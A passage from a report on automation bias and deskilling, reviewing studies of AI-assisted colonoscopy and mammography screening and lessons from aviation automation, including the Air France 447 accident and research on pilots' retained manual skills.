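Okumura, Kudo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (*Endoscopy*, 2025). Their hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers used examinations from between January 2021 and December 2023, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

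Doctors counted as high detectors if their detection rate before the AI was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise. The study tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total of results against an expected rate. A lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the curve. In examinations without AI, high detectors improved over time and low detectors showed no significant change.

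Three years is much longer than three months, but doctors may improve over that time for unrelated reasons. Suppose a doctor's rate would have risen by five points without AI, but exposure to AI reduced the gain to two. The study would record an improvement, even though the rate would have been three points higher without AI. As in Poland, the same doctors worked with and without the software, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with.

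An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the results reassuring but notes that the study took place at one centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the software among its authors. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors. That study included only experienced ones.

#### The dispute over cancers

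In February 2026, Henry and East pointed out that, in the Japanese data, the group examined without AI had higher detection rates for larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas (whose cells look most abnormal) and invasive cancer. They suggest that the software may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, the AI would be giving wrong help even while the overall adenoma detection rate rose.

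The Japanese researchers' answer, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), confirms invasive cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and high-grade adenoma rates of 4.6% and 3.0%. But it stresses that the numbers are small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and that the overall rate of advanced growths did not differ significantly. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. Doctors rarely need software to see something that large, so the researchers think the groups probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

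The counts support a weaker version of the criticism than the percentages do. The reply reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, the rates per patient are 3.4% and 3.1%, which is hardly any difference. For cancers, they are 1.3% without AI and 0.7% with it. The published percentages don't match these rates, so they seem to use a different denominator, perhaps the number of growths found. Nobody assigned the patients at random, so the difference in cancers could reflect which patients were examined in which room.

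### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Norwegian doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 earlier colonoscopies. The trial covered 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

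| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their unadjusted rate was still higher after removal than at the start, largely because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each after removal. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, the difference almost disappeared (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage. Three of the six did better after the AI than before it, and three did worse.

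For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Given a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it can't rule out a fall of several points. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so if the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, the Norwegian trial would not have detected the same problem.

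The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their examinations in the last phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade after doctors stop using it. In that case, the Polish study is more relevant to outages, because doctors in an outage were using the AI until recently and haven't had weeks to readjust.

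### Trainees who learned with the software

The study by Orzeszko and colleagues found no sign that training with AI prevents doctors from learning to search without it. It compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts during training to look more carefully.

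The difference of 5.3 points (after rounding) has a narrow confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6, because it is based on 6,000 patients. But only six people received the training, three in each group, so one unusually careful doctor could produce much of the difference. The study also did not assign the trainees to the two kinds of training at random.

### Benefit while the AI is on

Zhou cites a summary of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Detection of advanced growths rose less, from 11.5% to 12.7%. The American Gastroenterological Association nevertheless makes no recommendation for or against the software, because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths is very uncertain.

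The largest recent test comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports that the VA then decided to buy the software for all its facilities.

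The German trial of EndoMind was less encouraging. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports on 914 patients and ten examiners, each with more than ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it, not a significant difference. The researchers had planned for a gain of nine points, and estimated that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm the smaller gain they saw.

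Neither study shows whether doctors got worse without the AI. The American researchers had no record of which examinations used the software, so they could not analyze those done without it separately, and they describe deskilling as undetermined. The German trial measured detection with and without AI over the same period, but it has no earlier figures for the same examiners. An editorial on the VA study, quoted in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), warns that the software could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the software is removed.

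### A control group that AI has already changed

Budzyń, Mori and their colleagues also conclude from the Polish figures that results from the "no AI" group in trials of AI may not match ordinary care. As in the Kenyan trial, using the AI may already have changed the doctors in that group.

A trial run at the Polish centres after the software arrived would have found a detection rate of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate before the software arrived was 28.4%, so 25.3% is a loss of 3.1 points. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how a trial could measure a benefit from AI when the AI had only partly offset a decline it caused.

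It is unclear whether this has happened in published trials. Zhou objects that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors in the "no AI" group had used AI before. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues, which compared a busy centre's results before and after it adopted the software and found that detection had fallen. That fits the argument, but results in routine use can disappoint for other reasons. In another study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, doctors who were free to choose turned the software on in only 52% of examinations.

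The VA study largely avoids the problem because whole facilities either received the software or did not. Its control doctors give a much better estimate of ordinary care, and detection still rose about five points more at the facilities with AI than at the control facilities. So contaminated control groups can't explain the entire benefit. They could explain part of the gap between this gain and the eight points in the pooled trials, but so could the VA doctors' higher starting rate and the examinations in which they left the software off.

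The trial can also understate the AI's benefit. If doctors learn from the AI, as the high detectors in Japan may have, the "no AI" group does better than it would under ordinary care.

### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without. Doctors who start with AI may carry its effects into their second period, so they can't represent doctors who have never used it. A better design would keep some centres free of AI until the main comparison is complete.

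The trial would record every doctor's detection rate before any of them had the software, then randomly assign whole centres to receive it or carry on without it. At the centres with AI, a computer would switch it off on randomly chosen days, as in Poland. The estimated effect of exposure would be the change in the detection rate from the start of the trial to those days, minus the change at the centres without AI. If detection fell from 28% to 24% at the centres with AI and from 28% to 27% at the others, the estimate would be a loss of three percentage points. The subtraction would remove the influence of seasons, national policy and ordinary practice, as long as these affected both groups equally.

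After a year or more, the centres would remove the AI completely and keep measuring for several months. A recovery within days would suggest that the doctors had only been paying less attention, while a slow recovery or none would suggest lost skill. A test on recorded videos with known polyps would help distinguish these explanations. Doctors who spotted the polyps in the test but found fewer in patients would still be able to recognise polyps but would have changed how they search. The trial should also record withdrawal times and count advanced adenomas separately, since a drop in detection would matter less if it affected only tiny adenomas.

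Before starting, the researchers would have to decide how large a loss still counts as "no worse". Ruling out a fall of more than two percentage points from a detection rate of 28% would take roughly 7,900 examinations without AI in each group, for an 80% chance of success if there is no loss. The real number would be higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. None of the deskilling studies had nearly that many, but the VA alone performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The VA also has detection rates from before the software arrived, but because it decided to equip every facility, it will soon have few unexposed doctors for comparison.

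ACCEPT, the trial that supplied the Polish data, is still running and should help show whether AI reduces cancer and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*. But the trial assigns patients by date, so the same doctors perform colonoscopies with and without AI. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, ACCEPT will compare AI with a lower standard of care than patients had before the trial.

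## Breast screening when AI replaces a second reader

The hospitals in the colonoscopy studies kept all their doctors when they installed AI, but a breast screening programme may not, because AI can take over the work of one of its readers. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the German version, in which the two radiologists read independently. If either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading is the original baseline, and it takes a lot of specialist time to find about six cancers per 1,000 women.

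Region Skåne (2024), a Swedish health authority, distinguishes three uses of AI in screening: reading support, triage and replacement of readers.

| Use of the AI | Human readers per image | If the AI is down | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt beside both readers | Two | Two radiologists read, as before | Two radiologists can still find it |
| Triage | One for low-risk images, two for the rest | Most images lack a second reader | Usually one radiologist can still find it |
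| Replacement | One | Every image lacks a second reader | One radiologist can still find it |

Only the first use keeps the old workflow intact. The other two save labour by removing human readings, so they count as workflow removal.

### Triage in the MASAI trial

In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI triage, software gave each examination a risk score. Lower-risk examinations went to one radiologist and the rest to two, and the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction in workload given in Nordic Life Science's *AI*. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

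A higher detection rate doesn't prove that women are better off, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

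The researchers decided in advance that an increase in interval cancers of up to 20% would count as "no worse", a limit the Kenyan trial lacked. The result narrowly met this standard, as the confidence interval includes an 18% increase, or about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. Screening with AI therefore found about 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after those two years or not at all. Finding them early may still save lives, but two years of follow-up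 can't show how many.

MASAI is strong evidence that triage leaves women as a group no worse off while the AI works normally, since the results include the AI's ordinary mistakes. It did not test an AI that breaks or deteriorates. If a fault gave every examination a low score, only one person would read each examination, and that reader would see a reassuring score.

### The safety net in PRAIM

The German study, PRAIM, kept both readers. It covered 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023, and its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. Unlike most prompts, a safety-net alert appears only after the radiologist has read the images without it. If she judges them unsuspicious but the software classifies them as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area, and she must either accept the alert and change her decision or reject it.

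Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software rated 3,959 examinations highly suspicious. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these unsuspicious, so the software alerted them. They accepted the alert in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader may have noticed some of them.

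If this alert fails to appear, two radiologists still assess the woman's mammogram. As with the silent checks in Kenya, the risk is that they come to read less carefully.

The same software also tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist before radiologists read them. Radiologists who used the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Normal images may be quicker to read, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias.

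The study's counts contain a possible sign of omission errors. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the software computed the tag but did not show it to the readers, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI, so chance or selection could explain the gap. Even if the tag did cause it, the 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted an alert.

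After adjustment, the overall cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not rise. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become invasive.

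### How much a second reader adds

Suppose a screening programme has two readers, and each independently finds 75% of the 400 cancers among the women screened. Then 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the cancers are missed by both, so together the readers find about 94%. The programme then replaces one reader with an AI that finds 85%.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 375 | 25 |
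| One radiologist and a working AI | 385 | 15 |
| One radiologist and an AI that silently marks nothing | 300 | 100 |

When the AI works, the programme finds 10 more cancers than with double reading. When the AI fails silently, the programme finds 75 fewer, and detection falls to 75%. On these numbers, the programme would be worse off than with double reading if the AI were broken more than about 12% of the time, or six weeks a year.

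Real readers are less independent than this. A small tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for both to see, so they tend to miss the same cancers. In some programmes, the second reader can also see the first one's opinion. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that agreement between British readers depended on who read first and which reader was more experienced. A cancer that one reader spotted can also be dismissed at the meeting after the readings.

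Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on 42,236 examinations in which a single radiologist found 46.9% of cancers and double reading found 51.7%. The second reader added about 5 percentage points. If two readers with the single radiologist's sensitivity missed cancers independently, the gain would have been about 25 points, for a total of 72%. AI combined with a single radiologist found 60.2%, apparently because the AI's mistakes differed more from the radiologist's than a second radiologist's did.

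Replacement looks much safer with these figures than in the invented example. A working AI gains 8.5 points over double reading and a silent failure loses 4.8, so the programme would find more cancers on average unless the AI were broken almost two-thirds of the time. But as detection rose, so did the share of healthy women with a false alarm, from 2.3% to 4.2%. The calculation also assumes that a radiologist paired with a broken AI reads as well as one working without AI.

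The effect of replacement also depends on which reader the AI replaces. In the Danish data behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so replacing them would lose more than replacing the first readers.

An increase in the total number of cancers found can also hide newly missed cancers in some women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a prospective study with 115 cancers. Two radiologists found 105, and the AI found the other 10. If the AI had replaced one radiologist, the programme would have found those 10 but missed four or five that only the replaced radiologist had seen.

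### The influence of AI on the remaining reader

Evidence that missing prompts mislead readers is more than twenty years old. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with a prompting program's output. They chose the cases so that the program had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. Another 19 readers then saw the same images without the program.

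| What the program did with the cancer | Readers who recalled it, with the program | Readers who recalled it, without the program |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without them, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%. The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, and the group with the program also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers. Readers in that group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would account for part of the gap.

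The readers in the first group had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers, but this time it missed two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it missed the same proportion as before, and five found the prompts more useful than before. A screening programme therefore can't count on its readers to notice that the software has deteriorated.

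In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammograms. They told the radiologists that the suggestions came from an AI, and made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time after correct suggestions and 20% after wrong ones. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists did much worse after wrong suggestions. Like the trial of physicians in Pakistan, this experiment had no unaided comparison group.

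In a newer test, *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from England's screening service read images with and without a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% when they read with the AI six weeks later. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images with the AI.

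The same readers did not simply follow the AI. On the 14 cancer-free cases where it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten would have recalled unaided but only two with the AI, even though the AI had placed three prompts on it. Because readers also recalled fewer cancer-free cases, some of the fall in sensitivity could reflect a general reluctance to recall in the second session, which was always the one with the AI. The test set was also unusual because the AI was wrong on almost half the cases.

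*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI became more accurate, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This search pattern helps when the AI marks the right place but harms detection when the cancer is somewhere else.

Reading an examination before seeing the AI's advice may give less protection than PRAIM's design relies on. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 examinations after researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. Radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36% of cases when it came before their own decision, and switched to it in 34% when it came afterwards. Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, a much better result than Jabbour and colleagues obtained with chest X-rays. But the radiologists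 always saw the heatmaps in their last session, so practice may have helped.

Some readers distrust AI instead. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review first readings by either an AI or a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the radiologists' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Most of these corrections removed false alarms, so they provide little evidence about cancers the AI leaves unmarked.

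### The case for replacement

The strength of the case depends on a programme's alternatives to using AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, put the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. Sjödin (2025) notes that training a breast radiologist takes many years. If a programme can't fill its posts, its realistic alternatives may be longer waits or single reading without AI. If the AI then failed, women would get worse screening than they did under double reading, but not necessarily worse than they would get if the programme refused the AI.

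The average results are also good. In a Swedish study summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. Imperial College London reports that an AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women in British data, while the first human reader found 7.54. A programme could reasonably accept a worse result in a rare failure in order to find more cancers every year, but it would then have to defend the AI on the basis of that trade-off.

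Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI on examinations from 50,000 women and settled disagreements through arbitration, as British screening does. Final sensitivity was 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for two human readers. These figures are low because they count every cancer found in the next 39 months. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later. Cautious human arbitrators reduced that share to about 8%, which removed much of the AI's potential benefit.

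Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Allowing for the extra arbitrations, the researchers estimated a 40% saving in reading time. In Norway, the saving is small relative to radiologists' total work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculate that reading screening mammograms takes 6.5 person-years annually, or 9% of the workload at the country's breast centres. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 person-years. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than the replacement saved.

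### Keeping a way back to double reading

To return to double reading, a programme would need enough people who can still read mammograms without AI, a way to detect silent failures, and a plan for outages. The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of the reading time required, at one minute per reading.

A short outage is manageable because screening images can wait. Norway screens about 4,750 women a week, so a week without AI would require 4,750 extra readings, or about 79 hours of work shared among 16 centres. In a long outage, the country would need the full 3.3 person-years again. Norwegian radiologists spend most of their time on other breast work, so many of the radiologists needed would still be employed, but managers would have to postpone other tasks. A service that had used the saving to leave posts empty would not have those radiologists available.

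Sampled double reading means that two radiologists read a random share of images without seeing the AI's output. A 5% sample in Norway would take about 12,400 extra readings a year, or 0.16 person-years. This takes little staff time and gives readers regular practice, but it would reveal a failure slowly. Even the complete silent failure in the invented example would cause only one or two extra missed cancers a month in a sample of that size. A programme would notice sooner by checking each day what share of images the AI flags, and by rerunning it on stored images with known cancers after every update. Stored images would not reveal a problem caused by new X-ray equipment, though. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a model that was accurate at installation can lose accuracy without anyone noticing. According to IT Brief UK,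 researchers who ran an AI at 12 London screening sites concluded that it needs continued adjustment as equipment and patients change.

Reports from screening services in 2025 and 2026 focus on cancers, recalls and workload. There is little public evidence on reserve readers, sampled double reading or outage plans. PRAIM kept both readers, and the vendor monitored the AI's predictions during the study. In the British data, the AI could not process 8.7% of examinations, such as those of women with breast implants. Two humans would still have to read these, so a service would keep some double reading, but not on a typical sample of women.

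Sjödin lists six Swedish regions that plan to introduce AI-supported mammography, and Sweden is about to switch to one human reader plus AI, according to an interview published by the Irish health service, the HSE. The UK is still running a trial. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* describes a Scottish study of 17 ways to add AI to screening. The best combination used AI both as the second reader and as an extra safeguard reader. If one system fills both roles, a single fault could disable both.

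## Airline pilots when the autopilot hands back control

When an autopilot disconnects in flight, a pilot has to take over within seconds, whereas a screening service whose AI breaks down can leave mammograms unread for a week. Most cockpit automation is conventional software, not AI in the modern sense, but like an AI assistant, it requires people to monitor it and take over when it fails. For more than forty years, researchers have studied how well people do both.

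### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. The rest includes taking over in an emergency, when something is usually wrong with the process and the operator needs more skill than usual. But an operator who has spent months watching an automatic system has had less practice than one who controlled the process by hand, and may have become inexperienced again.

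Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who has to take over at once must act without it.

She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. A plant could therefore pass a test of its fallback when it installed the automation and fail the same test twenty years later with the same equipment.

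Monitoring is no easier, because after about half an hour people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which in this report's terms means she preferred missing help to wrong help. She advised against building computers whose performance declines gradually, as a tired person's does, because the decline is hard to spot.

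She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She expected the most reliable systems to need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever have to intervene. Her argument drew on earlier studies and did not establish how much worse people perform after automation fails than they would have without it.

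### A flight task with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this directly in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and they included an unaided group, which the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan lacked. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

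Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong. In 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to prompt them six times, and gave a wrong instruction six times.

| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid | Right without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
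| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The figures are averages per student, and differences were calculated before rounding. For the silent events, any response counted as right. The 6.0 in the third row is the unaided group's total minus its other scores.

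Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted it. The aid raised the average score but was not fail-to-baseline. If students had kept behaving the same way, its average benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five.

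Students relied on the aid and made errors even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Still, those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors.

A second experiment in the same report tested remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Neither a second person nor an on-screen "Verify" prompt significantly reduced errors. Telling students that they had to check the aid made no significant difference compared with ordinary training. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but had no effect on the events they missed when the aid was silent. This gives some support to the EU's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias, although the students who received the explanation still followed 43%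 of the wrong instructions.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial with professional pilots rather than students. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had been reminded beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The article gives no results for pilots who flew without the message system.

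### More automation and harder takeovers

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system that chooses an action, for example, is more automated than one that only organises information for a person to act on. Their meta-analysis also covered complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand, whereas Skitka's aid kept running and gave wrong help.

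As the degree of automation rose, people generally did better while it worked and worse after it broke down. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. In the experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. People who still choose the action themselves may understand the situation better, which would make it easier for them to take over.

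The −0.90 rank correlation is less decisive than it looks, because only two of those experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. It also shows how consistently performance fell, not by how much. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex real systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis is still a good reason to test takeovers separately whenever a system moves from informing people to deciding for them.

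### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew members. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic a few hours later, killing everyone on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the passages quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In normal law, the computers limit the pilot's commands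 so that the aircraft can't stall. Alternate law lacks this protection.

The aircraft was flying level at about 35,000 feet, and the crew could have kept it there by leaving its pitch and thrust roughly where they were. Instead, the pilot at the controls overcorrected the aircraft's roll and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither pilot mentioned the warning or the stall, and that the A330 does not directly show its pilots the angle at which the wings meet the air. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

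#### The conditions that failed

The clearest failure was in retained skill. According to AVweb, the copilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They had probably never learned to do this, since an autopilot gives pilots little chance to learn it in cruise.

The pilots also took over an aircraft in an unfamiliar state. It had lost its stall protection, it was in turbulence, and its instruments disagreed. Bainbridge's operators might need a quarter of an hour to understand the state of their plant, but these pilots had to act at once with incomplete information.

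The crew lost the autopilot's help and also got misleading help from the stall warning. The computers rejected extremely low airspeed readings as invalid, and the stall warning depended on those readings. Deep in the stall, the warning therefore stopped while the nose was high and started again when the pilot correctly lowered it. As Flying reported, the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds and more realistic simulator exercises.

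To judge the situation independently, the pilots would have had to rely on something other than the airspeed display. Airbus's procedure for this was to set a known pitch and thrust, but the crew did not carry it out. The automation left them in control of the aircraft, whereas in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents it counteracted the pilots' inputs.

Workflow removal seems to have played little part, since the airline had not taken a pilot away. Two qualified pilots were in the cockpit while the captain rested, as is normal on a long flight, but their cooperation broke down.

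The Air France Flight 447 accident alone can't establish that crews now do worse than they did before automation. In December 1974, ice blocked the airspeed probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 that had just left New York. Its crew trusted the falsely high readings, pulled the nose up and stalled. They had far less automation than the Air France pilots and made much the same mistake. Other Airbus crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise before 2009 and landed safely. Flight 447 shows in detail how a takeover can fail, but not how often takeovers fail now or would have failed in an earlier generation.

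Before the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had analysed earlier cases of probe icing and confirmed how serious they were, but decided not to require airlines to replace the probes, AVweb reports. In effect, EASA was relying on crews to cope whenever the probes iced over. Air France had begun replacing the probes two days before the crash.

### The skills pilots kept and lost

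*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which manual flying skills pilots retain after long use of automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots flew in a simulator while the researchers varied which systems were on. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which handles navigation.

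The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, though Casner and colleagues describe them as somewhat rusty. With both the autopilot and the display of suggested control inputs switched off, pilots strayed off course in only one of 48 arrival tasks. They missed 10% of altitude assignments during the arrivals, compared with 2% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few pilots. All 16 had practised flying by hand extensively when they first trained, but only two said they still did so at least sometimes with all these aids off.

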